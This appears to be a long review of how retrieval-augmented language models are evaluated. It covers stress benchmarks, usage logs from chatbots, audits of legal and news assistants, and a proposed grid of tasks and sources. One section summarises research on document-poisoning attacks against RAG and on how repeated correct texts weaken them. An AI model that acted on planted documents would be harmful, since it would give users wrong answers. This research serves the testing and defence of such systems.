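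When the models searched all the versions together, about 79% of the articles they received were damaged. Three of the five models still did better with retrieval than without it. The mixture is less misleading than a 79% damage rate might seem, because half of the damaged versions still point only to the right option, and a quarter contain it alongside a contradiction.

Yang and colleagues sensibly warn against treating results on this mixture as a measure of the worst case, since accuracy was much lower when systems were given only factually corrupted material. Their figures give little support to their further claim that confusing the two would reverse the ranking of systems. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 change places between the mixture and factual corruption, and they are less than two points apart under factual corruption.

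The preprint describes RAGStress as unsuitable for ranking models in general, judging retrievers on their own, judging open-ended answers, estimating how often real attacks succeed, or testing systems that combine several facts, hold conversations or act as agents. The researchers also say that it does not predict failure rates on any particular deployed collection. The company could use it to decide which kinds of error to look for first in its manuals, but not to estimate how many customers would get a wrong answer.

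### Planted documents and repeated facts

Studies of planted documents have mostly used familiar question sets. *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), for example, uses Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, as three earlier studies did.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks on five standard question sets and on ten expanded versions, two for each set, to which they had added more texts containing the right answers. Most attacks often worked on the standard sets but much less often on the expanded ones, although one remained more effective than the rest.

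The difference seems to come from how often the collection repeats a fact. For most of the Natural Questions items tested, the top five results without an attack contained only one text with the right answer, so a planted document had little competition. In the expanded versions, the search returned several correct texts, which gave the model more evidence for the right answer. Zhang and colleagues also found that attacks were less effective in conversations than on single questions.

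Narrow benchmarks can therefore overstate fragility as well as understate it. A system that searches the web for a well-known fact may find it on dozens of pages, and this repetition gives some protection that the standard sets lack. But a manual may describe each setting only once, in which case the standard sets could be the more realistic test. And repetition helps only if the copies are right. If a company has pasted an outdated instruction into twenty help articles, the one article with the new instruction is outnumbered.

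### How often each fault occurs

A model can do well with ordinary search results and poorly with constructed faults, because the two kinds of test measure different things. Tests with ordinary search results measure the harm done by whatever faults the search happens to return, and false statements are probably rare among Wikipedia passages. When the faults are constructed, the test measures how much harm a particular fault does once it has reached the model.

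To get from the second result to the first, one needs to know how often each fault occurs. If fault $f$ reaches the model on a share $\pi_f$ of questions and lowers accuracy by $d_f$ when it does, then, leaving aside questions with several faults, the total loss is

$$L=\sum_f \pi_f\, d_f$$

Factual corruption lowered Qwen3 32B's accuracy by 70 points in RAGStress. If the loss were the same in a company's collection, the effect on overall accuracy would depend on how many questions had only corrupted articles as evidence. Accuracy would fall by 0.07 points, too little for anyone to notice, if this were true of one question in a thousand, and by 7 points if it were true of one in ten.

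How often each fault occurs also affects which one the company should fix first. Numeric typos lowered the same model's score by 7.5 points, so they would need to be more than nine times as common as factual corruption to lower the overall score as much. They could be that common in a collection of scanned tables.

These losses may not carry over to natural faults if the constructed ones differ from them. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) compares evidence from real searches about factual claims with two synthetic datasets. The synthetic datasets exaggerated features that are rare in real search results, which made models seem to rely on retrieved text more than they do. Since a model that relies less on its documents is harder to mislead, tests with synthetic conflicts may overstate the harm.

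RAGuard comes closest to measuring how often retrieval returns faulty documents. It found a misleading post among the top five results for 45% of claims. But those were disputed political claims, and the collection was made by searching Reddit for them, so the figure is no guide to a help centre. In RAGStress and the poisoning experiments, the researchers decided how many faulty documents to add. The company therefore can't tell from these studies whether faulty documents would spoil one answer in ten or one in ten thousand. To find out, it would have to check the passages its own system retrieves for real customers.

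## Observation of deployed systems

A company that deploys a retrieval-augmented model could learn a lot from records of its customers' questions, but few companies publish such records. The largest public ones come from general chatbots. They give a fair idea of what people ask for, but many of these requests need no retrieval, and the records rarely show whether an answer was right.

### What people ask ChatGPT

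In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) took one message from each of about 1.1 million sampled conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and mid-2025. All but one of the researchers had ties to OpenAI. To protect privacy, no researcher read the messages. A language model put each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and the researchers grouped the categories into seven topics.

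By mid-2025, practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to advice, made up about 29% of messages. Writing and seeking information each made up 24%. Seeking information had grown from 14% a year earlier.

Seeking information is the topic closest to the standard question sets, but it is much broader. It includes shopping questions and recipes, and even its category for specific facts includes requests that can't be answered in five tokens, such as "Tell me about Marie Curie and her main contributions to science". It also leaves out some short factual questions, such as "How do you say Happy Birthday in Hindi?", which the classifier's instructions count as translation.

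The classifier's topic labels are also only roughly reliable. On 149 messages from a public collection, its agreement with the most common human label was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human annotators agreed with one another even less (0.47). The classifier chose "seeking information" less often than they did, so the true share may be somewhat above 24%.

About 27% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 were work-related, and about 40% of these were for writing. In a separate classification by type of work activity, "getting information" covered 19.3% of all messages but only 6.7% of the work-related ones. In about two-thirds of writing messages, at work or elsewhere, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, for instance by editing or translating it, and a retriever can add little to such requests.

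The updates from 2026 suggest this difference has lasted. According to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, which covers the second quarter, people were more than twice as likely to ask for a finished output or task at work as outside it. The 2025 figures imply about the same ratio. But OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* lists information retrieval among the fastest-growing workplace tasks, so the 6.7% figure may be out of date. These updates draw mainly on individual accounts. OpenAI warns that its data for September 2026, which leave out enterprise accounts and its coding product Codex, probably underrepresent business and technical use.

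### Assistants inside companies

*AI in the Enterprise* (2026) analyses prompts to M365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft's assistant for office work. Information inquiries and requests to refine existing content together made up almost 60% of prompts. About another 20% were requests for other work on content, such as drafting, or for help with programming and analysis. Summaries, planning and meetings accounted for about 7%. The inquiries probably include many questions about company documents, but an inquiry can call for a long explanation, so 60% is a loose upper limit on the share of short factual questions.

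*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) covers ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to organisations. More than half of active users used it at least once for documentation or technical writing, nearly half for technical digital work, and a large share to look up facts and figures. Measured by share of messages, use was more concentrated in a few tasks.

The share of users who ask factual questions can differ greatly from the share of messages that are factual questions. Suppose an office has 100 users, and each week 60 of them ask one factual question each while 20 make 30 drafting requests each. In that office, 60% of users ask factual questions, but about 9% of messages are factual questions. A company that wants to know how many answers retrieval might make worse needs the share of messages. Surveys of what employees use an assistant for usually measure the share of users.

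### Questions to assistants that search

None of these records separate the messages that led to a search from the rest. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied only assistants with web search. For seven weeks in spring 2025, visitors to a public website could ask two anonymous assistants any question and vote for the better response. The site collected 24,069 conversations from 11,650 users in 136 countries.

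GPT-4.1 sorted the prompts into nine kinds of intent. Its labels agreed well with people's on 150 prompts in English, Russian and Chinese (0.81), although this figure takes account of a second label for each prompt. Three of the researchers had agreed less with one another when they could give only one label (0.65).

Factual lookups made up 19.3% of the prompts. The others asked for things like analysis, recommendations, explanations or help with a task. Prompts averaged 57 words, compared with 16 in SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions used in the experiments with ten sources. About 22% of the conversations had more than one turn.

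The 19.3% depends on a fairly strict definition. Miroyan and colleagues also had a language model check samples of 100 prompts for particular properties, and by that test many more prompts resemble benchmark questions:

| Property of the prompt | SimpleQA | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Expects one verifiable answer | 97% | 43% |
| Asks for exact details, such as names or dates | 97% | 41% |
| Asks for recent or real-time information | 7% | 35% |
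| Concerns a niche or lesser-known subject | 51% | 7% |

The last row lends some support to the older question sets. It shows that people who tried these assistants asked mostly about well-known things, which weakens the criticism that Natural Questions has too many well-known subjects. In that respect, Natural Questions may be closer to everyday web questions than sets that seek out obscure facts, though it is still a poor guide to a company's products.

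Visitors to a site that compares chatbots are an unusual group. Technology comparisons were the largest topic among the English prompts, at 22%. The site also asked people not to submit private information, so the prompts probably include almost no questions about internal documents.

### How much use resembles a short factual question

About one in five is a reasonable estimate for general assistants, since the ChatGPT topics and the Search Arena labels both give figures close to that. The uncertainty is large, because the share could be below 10% for work messages, judging by the 6.7% for getting information, and above 40% if it includes every prompt that calls for one verifiable answer.

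The estimate also depends on the denominator. If only messages that seek information or practical guidance ever led to a search, the 24% of ChatGPT messages that seek information would make up 45% of the messages that matter for retrieval. Most of these wouldn't be short factual questions, but the example shows how much excluding writing requests can change the share.

A prompt can also match the benchmark's task but not its source. In Search Arena, 58% of prompts were in English and about 65% did not ask for recent information. If these traits were independent of each other and of intent, about 7% of prompts would be factual lookups in English that an old copy of Wikipedia might answer. The true share could well be lower, because people often look up current facts, such as prices or scores.

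Even the answers to factual lookups averaged 168 words. A model that finds the right name can still add a false sentence from an irrelevant page, and a program that only checks for the name would mark the response correct. So a benchmark that covers a fifth of the questions may cover less than a fifth of the possible errors.

### How current products search

In the standard tests, a retriever fetches a fixed number of passages once, from a collection that never changes. Miroyan and colleagues describe how assistants with web search instead draw on the open web and can refine their queries over several rounds, much as the agents in BrowseComp-Plus do on a fixed collection. In the records of their reasoning, some models also re-ranked the sources and discarded irrelevant ones before answering.

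It is hard to tell which part of a deployed product is robust. Miroyan and colleagues compared two of Perplexity's assistants that use the same search module. The one that reasons before answering cited more blogs and community sites and fewer Wikipedia articles than the one that doesn't. A test that gave both models the same ten passages would not show this difference, which affects what users read.

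One Perplexity model won 63.9% of its comparisons judged by users with a large amount of search text and 57.6% with a medium amount, but the same change made no significant difference for GPT-4o. Users tended to prefer longer responses and more citations, so the Perplexity model's gain may reflect how its responses looked as much as how accurate they were.

A live search is also hard to repeat because the same question can return different pages a week later. A change in a product's score may therefore come from the web, the search engine or the model. The frozen copy of Wikipedia avoids this problem. A provider may also run several versions of its search. Miroyan and colleagues tested OpenAI's search through its API, and they note that this version differs from the search in ChatGPT.

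Company assistants can be much simpler. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a one-month pilot in which the system fetched the top documents for each query from a company's wikis, policy manuals, help articles and product documentation. A language model then wrote a response with citations. Apart from the documents, this is close to the standard setup, so fixed-passage tests are still relevant to some deployed systems.

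### What users' reactions can tell

Since logs contain no answer key, researchers sometimes use users' reactions to assess responses. Chatterji and colleagues used a model to classify, from a user's next message, whether the previous response had satisfied them. By July 2025, the model rated more than four times as many interactions good as bad. However, its ratings barely agreed with people's (an agreement score of 0.14). When a user had given a response a thumbs-down, the model was about equally likely to rate the interaction good or bad.

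Votes seem more reliable, but they don't measure accuracy either. Three experts judged 100 comparisons from Search Arena and, excluding ties, agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a statistical model of the votes, users favored citations that didn't support the adjacent claim nearly as much as citations that did (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. If a bad passage led an assistant to make a false claim and cite a source for it, users might well prefer that response.

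One of the experiments comes close to measuring robustness in real use. Miroyan and colleagues put Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without search, on the part of the site meant for ordinary chat. They hid the citations and let users compare the two versions:

| Users' verdict | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Search version better | 143 | 26% |
| No difference | 245 | 45% |
| Version without search better | 156 | 29% |

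These votes provide no evidence that search made responses worse overall. If they were scores, the no-degradation rate would be 0.71, well below the rates that most models reached on Wikipedia questions. But the rate would be only 0.73 for two equally good versions if 45% of the votes were ties and the rest were split evenly.

Preferences differed by task, which the average does not show. Users preferred the search version for factual lookups (p = 0.012). For text processing, such as rewriting or summarising, they leaned towards the version without search, though this could be chance (p = 0.077). Miroyan and colleagues suggest that presentation may explain this, because the version without search used more lists and headings. A test made up only of factual questions would have missed the possible drawback of search for text processing.

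### Audits of legal and news products

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), a team mostly from Stanford, measured how often legal research products are wrong. They put 202 questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that answer from large legal databases, then checked the responses. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was false or if it claimed support from a source that didn't provide it.

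Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and GPT-4 without retrieval on 43%. Retrieval from a good database therefore seems to help, but a no-degradation rate can't be calculated from this comparison, because the commercial tools may differ from GPT-4 in more than their access to documents.

One of the errors shows that a relevant source can still lead to a wrong answer. Asked about the legal standard for abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real case on the topic, and the answer would have been right before 2022. Ranking documents by similarity to the question does not in itself favor the case that replaced *Casey*.

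The error rates lawyers see in their own work may differ from the 17% and 33%, because the researchers chose questions to probe for weaknesses, and some contained false premises. Ordinary legal work might involve fewer such questions, or more that depend on a recent change in the law. The tools have also had two years to improve.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025) carried out a much larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 responses that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31% of responses, and 20% had major accuracy problems. One assistant named Francis as the current pope after his death.

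A sourcing problem here means that the response's attributions were missing, misleading or incorrect, not that a bad source caused a wrong answer. An assistant can state a fact correctly but credit it to the wrong broadcaster, or misreport an accurate article. Outside auditors usually see the response and its citations but not everything the system retrieved, so they often can't tell whether the search failed or the model misread what it found. The 31% is therefore a poor estimate of how often retrieval does harm, though it is a serious figure for anyone who relies on the citations.

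### What goes wrong inside companies

People who build a system can see the retrieved documents as well as the answers. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) identifies seven ways such systems fail, drawing on three systems for research, education and biomedical questions. Three of the failures occur before the model reads anything: the collection lacks the answer, the retriever ranks the right document too low, or the software leaves a retrieved document out of the model's input. In the other four, the model overlooks an answer in its input, ignores the requested format, answers too generally or too specifically, or leaves out information.

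Tests on short factual questions cover some of these failures well, particularly documents ranked too low and answers that the model overlooks. They reveal little about format or completeness, because an answer that is just a name is rarely in the wrong format or incomplete.

*Deploying Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Prabhune and Berndt, 2024) describes a pilot at an IT company in much the same situation as the company with the manuals. Its customers run different versions of its products, so support staff had to check documents that varied by product and version before replying, and they often had to ask the engineers. The information was spread over unconnected knowledge bases, ticketing systems and databases, in formats that included PDFs, spreadsheets and web pages.

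Before the pilot, Prabhune and Berndt surveyed its users, who came from departments including engineering, customer support and legal. Most wanted the assistant to search across the company's separate systems. Some worried about how to phrase questions or whether the answers would be accurate, but 41% had no concerns. The survey records what people expected, so it can't show which problems mattered most in use.

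Reports like these, together with the legal audit, point to failures that a question set over the 2018 Wikipedia could not reveal. The examples in the table are hypothetical:

| Failure | Example | Why the standard sets miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing document | Nobody has written an article about the customer's problem | Most of the questions have an answer in Wikipedia |
| Superseded version | The search finds the right page for last year's release | The collection holds one copy of each article, from one date |
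| Badly parsed table | A price ends up in the wrong row when software extracts text from a PDF | The standard collection leaves tables out |
| Separate systems | The fix is in a support ticket, but the assistant searches only the manuals | One collection holds everything the system may use |
| Access limits | The answer is in a file that this employee may not open | Every article is public |

Limits on which documents each user may see change what counts as a right answer. If a manager and a temporary worker ask the same question about salaries, the assistant may have to answer the manager and refuse the temporary worker. A benchmark with one answer key for all users can't represent this difference. A system that ignored the limits would score better on it, because it could use more documents.

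These accounts don show how common each failure is. They describe only a handful of systems, and organisations may be more willing to publish a pilot that went reasonably well. Even *EvidenT*'s pilot, with about 4,000 queries, had only 55 users at one organisation. Barnett and colleagues concluded that a RAG system can be fully validated only once it is in operation. Their conclusion fits the failures in the table, most of which depend on the state of a particular company's files. But it may be too strong, since a company that anticipated the problem could test for an outdated manual before launch.

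The no-degradation rate would detect almost none of these failures, even on the company's own questions, because the model could answer few of those questions without retrieval.

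## What a broader robustness benchmark would need

A broader benchmark would have to vary the task, the source and the scoring separately, which the comparison with WixQA doesn't do. Adding more question sets to the usual ones isn't enough. The benchmark would also need a baseline other than the model's unaided answers, since retrieval can't turn a right answer wrong if the model would have answered wrongly without it.

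### Five tasks and four sources

Suppose the designers choose five task types (short answers, long answers, verdicts on claims, summaries and conversational turns) and four knowledge sources (Wikipedia, web pages, product manuals and tables). Pairing every task with every source gives a grid of 20 cells. The grid leaves out code completion because it mostly draws on repositories and rarely on Wikipedia.

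Here are invented no-degradation rates for four of the cells:

| | Wikipedia | Manuals |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Long answers | 0.85 | 0.70 |

With only the first and last cells, the designers would see a fall of 0.25 but could not explain it. With all four, they can see that changing the source lowers the score by 0.05 for short answers and that changing the task lowers it by 0.10 on Wikipedia. If these effects added up, the last cell would be at 0.80. The remaining drop of 0.10 is an interaction, meaning that long answers from manuals are harder than the two separate changes would suggest.

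The questions in different cells should also be as alike as possible. From one help article about changing an email address, writers could produce a short question about which menu to open, a request for full instructions, a claim to check, a request for a summary and a follow-up question in a conversation. The same writers could follow the same instructions for every source, much as in the experiment by Miller and colleagues, where only the passages changed.

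Fensore, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?*, ran a small experiment that varied whether a question was simple or complex and whether its wording was close to that of the source document, with about 250 generated questions for each combination. When the wording was close, answers to complex questions were more similar to the reference answers than answers to simple ones were (0.672 against 0.637). When it was not, both kinds scored 0.578. Fensore and colleagues call these effects additive, but additive effects would give the same gap between complex and simple questions in both cases. Their own explanation, that complexity stops mattering once the search has failed, describes an interaction.

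They also examined how finely a benchmark should divide its questions. They generated 5,872 questions from web pages and sorted them into two, four or eight categories by complexity, answer type and wording. For complexity, the standard deviation of the category averages rose from 0.007 with two categories to 0.053 with eight. For answer type and wording, it was highest with four categories.

Some of this variation is probably noise, because small categories have less reliable averages. If we guess that individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 55 questions would vary by about 0.027 by chance. The observed variation with eight categories was 0.037 for answer type and 0.031 for wording. Two annotators agreed on the finest categories only 28.6% of the time, even though a match on the broader parent category also counted as agreement. The experiment used only one retriever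 and one model, but it gives little reason to split five task types much further.

### How many questions

With 200 questions in a cell and 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{200}}\approx 0.055$$

or about 5.5 points either way. Twenty cells then need 4,000 questions. Halving the margin would take 16,000. Some comparisons need more data than others:

| Quantity to estimate | Questions used | Margin (points) |
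|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in one cell | 200 | 5.5 |
| Accuracy on one task, across four sources | 800 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on one source, across five tasks | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| Difference between two cells | 400 | 7.8 |
| Interaction among four cells | 800 | 11.1 |

The grid would therefore measure the average effect of a task or source fairly well, but it would miss many interactions. The 10-point interaction in the invented example is about as large as its margin of error.

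Comparisons between models are more precise because both models answer the same questions. If exactly one of two models is right on 12% of the questions in a cell, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is about 4.8 points rather than 7.8.

With private sources, a model may also answer too few questions correctly without retrieval to measure how often retrieval makes its answers wrong. If it answers only 10% of the questions about manuals correctly without retrieval, a cell of 200 questions has 20 correct answers that retrieval could make wrong. If retrieval makes 40% of those wrong, the margin of error on that figure is plus or minus 21 points, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish a robust model from a fragile one.

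A second baseline solves most of this. The designers can give the model only the documents that contain the answer, then count how many of its right answers become wrong when it gets real search results instead. If it answers 170 of the 200 questions correctly with the first set of documents, they can measure the loss on 170 questions instead of 20. A loss of 20% would then have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

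### Which runs to cut

Cao and colleagues used six retrieval sizes and three document orders. With two retrievers run separately, each question needs 36 answers with documents and one without, or 37 in total. For 4,000 questions, each model would have to generate 148,000 answers.

Extra answers to the same question add little precision, because a model that gets a question right with 25 documents will usually get it right with 50. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.8, then 36 answers to each of 200 questions estimate average accuracy about as precisely as one answer to each of 248 questions. The margin of error is 5.0 points, compared with 5.5 for one answer to each of the 200 questions.

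A reduced design could keep most of the comparisons and add the missing baselines:

| Condition | Full design | Reduced design |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 1 | 2 |
| Right documents only | 0 | 1 |
| Right documents mixed with search results | 0 | 1 |
| Main retriever, usual order | 6 | 3 |
| Main retriever, two other orders | 12 | 2 |
| Second retriever | 18 | 1 |
| Answers per question | 37 | 10 |
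| Answers per model | 148,000 | 40,000 |

The three sizes could be 5, 25 and 100 documents, with the other orders and the second retriever tested only at 25. Mixing the right documents with search results shows whether extra passages distract the model when the answer is definitely in the set. Without this condition, the designers couldn't tell whether a wrong answer came from distraction or from a failed search.

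With these cuts, the design can't show whether order matters more with 100 documents than with 25. Its retrieval size robustness (RSR) also isn't comparable with that of Cao and colleagues, because RSR depends on how many sizes are tested. Pure noise on a continuous score gives an RSR of 0.42 with three sizes and 0.29 with six.

Generating the answers would be fairly cheap. *Web Retrieval-Aware Chunking (W-RAC) for Efficient and Cost-Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Allu, Kedia and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-4.1's prices as $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. At those prices, with passages of 100 words and answers of 150 tokens, the full design would cost about $1,900 per model and the reduced one about $300. Using a language model to mark the answers would add to this, and testing a model that reasons at length before answering could cost several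 times as much. Writing the questions would take much more human work. If a person needs 20 minutes to write and check each one, 4,000 questions would take more than 1,300 hours.

### When a small drop counts

Scores from different tasks are comparable only if a drop means roughly the same thing in each. One way to achieve this is to list the facts that a good answer needs and have a judge record which of them each response contains. A short answer may need one fact and a long one ten. The no-degradation rate can then include a tolerance $\delta$, so that an answer with documents counts as degraded only if

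$$f(q,k,o) < f(q,0)-\delta$$

In the earlier example, where documents displace each fact with 3% probability, the rate was 0.97 for one-fact answers but 0.74 for ten-fact ones. If a ten-fact answer may lose one fact without counting as degraded, its rate also rises to 0.97. A one-fact answer can't be allowed to lose a fact, because it would then never count as degraded.

The tolerance can also hide serious errors. A reply that leaves out the instruction to back up your files has lost only one fact in ten. The judges could mark some facts as essential, so that losing any of them always counts as an error. Support staff could help set the limit for the rest by comparing pairs of answers and choosing the one they would rather send to a customer.

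A tolerance does not remove all the noise, which is why the reduced design includes two runs without documents. The share of questions on which the second run scores at least as well as the first, within the same tolerance, shows how often answers hold up when nothing has changed. Call this share $N$. The designers can then report

$$D = N-\mathrm{NDR}_\delta$$

Suppose $N$ is 0.98 for short answers and 0.80 for summaries, while the no-degradation rates are 0.95 and 0.77. Retrieval then adds 3 points of degradation beyond chance in both cases, even though the no-degradation rates differ by 18 points. If a model's settings make it produce identical output on every run, the second run could use a slightly reworded instruction.

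### Using only the cells that matter

Products differ too much in their mix of uses for a public benchmark to choose one set of weights for everybody. It can publish the 20 results and let each company weight them by its own mix. For example, half of the questions to the company with the manuals might need long answers from the manuals, while 20% need short answers from the manuals, 20% are conversational turns about them, and 10% need short answers from tables.

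This company needs only four cells, or 800 questions and 8,000 answers per model in the reduced design. With 200 questions in each cell, the margin of error on its weighted accuracy is 3.2 points at 80% accuracy. Distributing the 800 questions in proportion to use would lower the margin to 2.8 points but leave only 80 questions for the tables.

### Filling the cells with existing questions

The cheapest way to fill the grid is to reuse question sets. These fit at least roughly:

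| | Wikipedia | Web pages | Manuals | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | Natural Questions, PopQA | CRAG | | OTT, TAT |
| Long answers | ASQA | MS MARCO | WixQA | |
| Verdicts | DialFact | RAGuard | | |
| Summaries | | Multi-News | | |
| Conversational turns | MTRAG | MTRAG | MTRAG | |

Other sets could fill some of the gaps in the grid, but combining sets creates a worse problem, because they also differ in how people wrote the questions, how hard the questions are and how complete the answer keys are. Any of these, rather than the source, could explain a difference in scores between ASQA and WixQA. MTRAG is more useful here because its annotators held the same kind of conversation about several sources.

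A broader benchmark would ideally use real users' questions, but few are available before a product launches. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, surveyed students about a planned chatbot for a university faculty in Warsaw and obtained 322 questions from 89 people. They also used Google's Gemini Notebook to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents.

The students' questions and the generated questions had little in common. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words, and one was just "Timetable?", while the generated questions averaged 15.7. The generated questions drew on 165 sources, compared with 53 for the students' questions. A quarter of the students' questions that had a matching source needed the academic calendar. All of the generated questions had an answer in the documents, but 49% of the students' questions had no single matching page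 because they required live data or personal information or were too vague.

A grid of generated questions would therefore never test whether a model declines questions it can't answer. Each cell needs some questions with no answer in the collection, and some where the right response is a clarifying question. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before launch. At 80% accuracy, 100 questions give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is enough to detect a large problem but not to choose between two similar systems. The students may also have written less in a survey than they would to a chatbot.

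### Generating questions automatically

*IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of short questions almost completely. It starts with a Wikipedia sentence that cites a source. A language model rewrites the claim so that it makes sense on its own, checks that the cited page supports it, and turns it into a small graph of linked facts. A program then hides one of the names in the graph, and the model writes a question whose answer is that name. The program can make the question harder by linking two graphs or by replacing a date with a phrase such as "9 months ago". It can also change a surname or date so that the question assumes something false.

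The method produced 1,838 questions in 16 hours for about $18, or one cent each. Student volunteers checked 200 of them and accepted 94.5%. At that price, 4,000 questions would cost about $40, and the designers could generate new ones whenever models had memorised the old ones.

However, IRB produces only short answers and depends on how Wikipedia uses citations. Do and colleagues say that extending it to scientific papers or case law would require a substantial redesign. Manuals would probably be harder still, since they seldom cite anything. The system being tested searches the cited web pages rather than Wikipedia itself, so IRB would fill the cell for short answers from the web and leave the other 19 empty.

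Their results also show that the mix of questions within a cell matters. The table gives the share of correct answers with no documents and with five retrieved documents.

| Model | Single-fact questions, no documents | Single-fact questions, five documents | False-premise questions, five documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.4% | 83.5% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.3% | 82.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.7% | 73.5% | 20.5% |

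When given documents, GPT-4.1 answers ordinary questions almost as well as GPT-5, but it nearly always misses a false premise. A benchmark cell without false-premise questions would make the two models look nearly equal.

RAG-Multi-Corpus covers a source that IRB can't. Allu and colleagues used this collection to test a way of splitting documents into passages. It contains 236 documents from five fictional organisations, including a bank and a university, in formats such as PDF, Word and PowerPoint. Its 786 questions include 180 about procedures, 139 comparisons and 108 with yes-or-no answers. One of the organisations seems to have documents but no questions.

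The collection is a good test of reading because a model can't have memorised facts about an invented bank. For the same reason, the no-degradation rate would be close to 1 whatever the model did, so the right-documents baseline is essential. The collection is also small, with only 24 questions about time or sequence, so an accuracy of 80% on those questions would have a margin of error of 16 points.

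The fictional documents may be easier to search than real ones. For the fictional university, the top six results included 88% of the relevant material on average. In Warsaw, the top five results included the right page for only 53% to 55% of the students' questions. The retrievers and measures differ, but a company should not expect search to work as well on its own documents as on an invented archive.

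### Whether generated questions rank systems correctly

Generated questions would still be useful if they ranked systems in the same order as real ones, and for search systems they often seem to. *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025), a report on a major annual comparison of search systems, describes similar rankings on real and generated queries. *GenTREC* (2025), which keeps existing search topics and generates the documents instead, found rank correlations (tau) of up to 0.95 with older collections built by people. But scores were higher on the generated collection, where more than 80% of every system's top ten results were relevant, compared with 30% to 50% on the older ones.

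The Warsaw results are less encouraging. A hybrid retriever, which combines BM25 with dense vectors, put the right page in its top five for 89.6% of the generated questions, and the dense retriever alone did so for 84.9%. On the students' questions, the figures were 52.7% and 54.5%. Kucia and Gawlik say the ranking "inverts", but the difference is only three questions out of 165, so it's safer to say that the hybrid's lead disappeared. That would still matter to the faculty, because the hybrid took 1.7 times as long per question. Neither retriever beat the much simpler method of always returning the five most requested pages, which would also have scored 54.5%.

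The evidence is worse for the models that write the answers. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* also compared five models on four datasets, two of them from a software company's internal assistants. The rankings on human and generated questions often differed, and some of the correlations were negative. Chance could explain part of the difference, since there were only five models and about 100 questions per dataset. GPT-4o's dual role, as the writer of the generated questions and one of the models tested, may also have contributed.

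Other studies have found this kind of bias more directly. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), models created test material and marked the results, mainly for machine translation, and each model ranked itself first. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge conversations, used GPT-5.5 to generate its material. When Claude Opus 4.7 generated the material instead, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh among 21 judges and Opus rose from eleventh to third, while the other models' ranks hardly changed.

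*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) also found this problem in search systems, with a bias towards those built on the model that wrote the queries. Combining two generating models brought the rankings closer to those from human data. A grid's designers could use at least two generating models and leave out each model's results on its own questions.

They could also check the rankings from generated questions against rankings from real ones before relying on them. *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (2026) does this for searches about half-remembered things, comparing how 27 retrieval systems rank on generated queries and on real queries from question-and-answer sites. For the grid, this would require real questions for every source, and ideally for every task. The check should cover robustness scores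 as well as accuracy.

### Whether more variety makes the ranking unstable

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, raise an objection to any benchmark with many different tasks. They treat a benchmark as an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates, and argue that the more differently the tasks rank the models, the more easily changes that should be irrelevant can alter the overall ranking.

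They measure disagreement, which they call diversity, from the ranks that each model receives. With $n$ tasks and $m$ models, let $R_i$ be the sum of model $i$'s ranks and $\bar R$ the average of these sums. Then

$$W = 1-\frac{12\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}{n^2(m^3-m)}$$

This is 0 if every task ranks the models identically, and close to 1 if the tasks rank them at random.

For benchmarks that average scores, the irrelevant change is to replace some of a task's correct labels with random ones. If the task keeps a share $\alpha_j$ of its labels and random labels give a score of $p_j$, model $i$'s score on task $j$ changes from $s_{ij}$ to

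$$s'_{ij}=\alpha_j s_{ij}+(1-\alpha_j)p_j$$

The second term is the same for every model, so the models keep their order on that task. But the gaps between them shrink, and the task has less influence on the average. Zhang and Hardt searched for the amounts of noise that change the overall ranking most. Across seven established benchmarks and a few constructed ones, the correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that could swap places was 0.96. Two of the constructed benchmarks have identical or random tasks, which probably raises the correlation.

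Noise could reverse 54% of the pairs on OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six varied tasks that was among the most diverse, and 11% on GLUE, whose tasks are more alike. These are worst cases, in which a task may lose up to about 99% of its correct labels. When every OpenLLM task kept at least half of its labels, noise could reverse 13% of the pairs.

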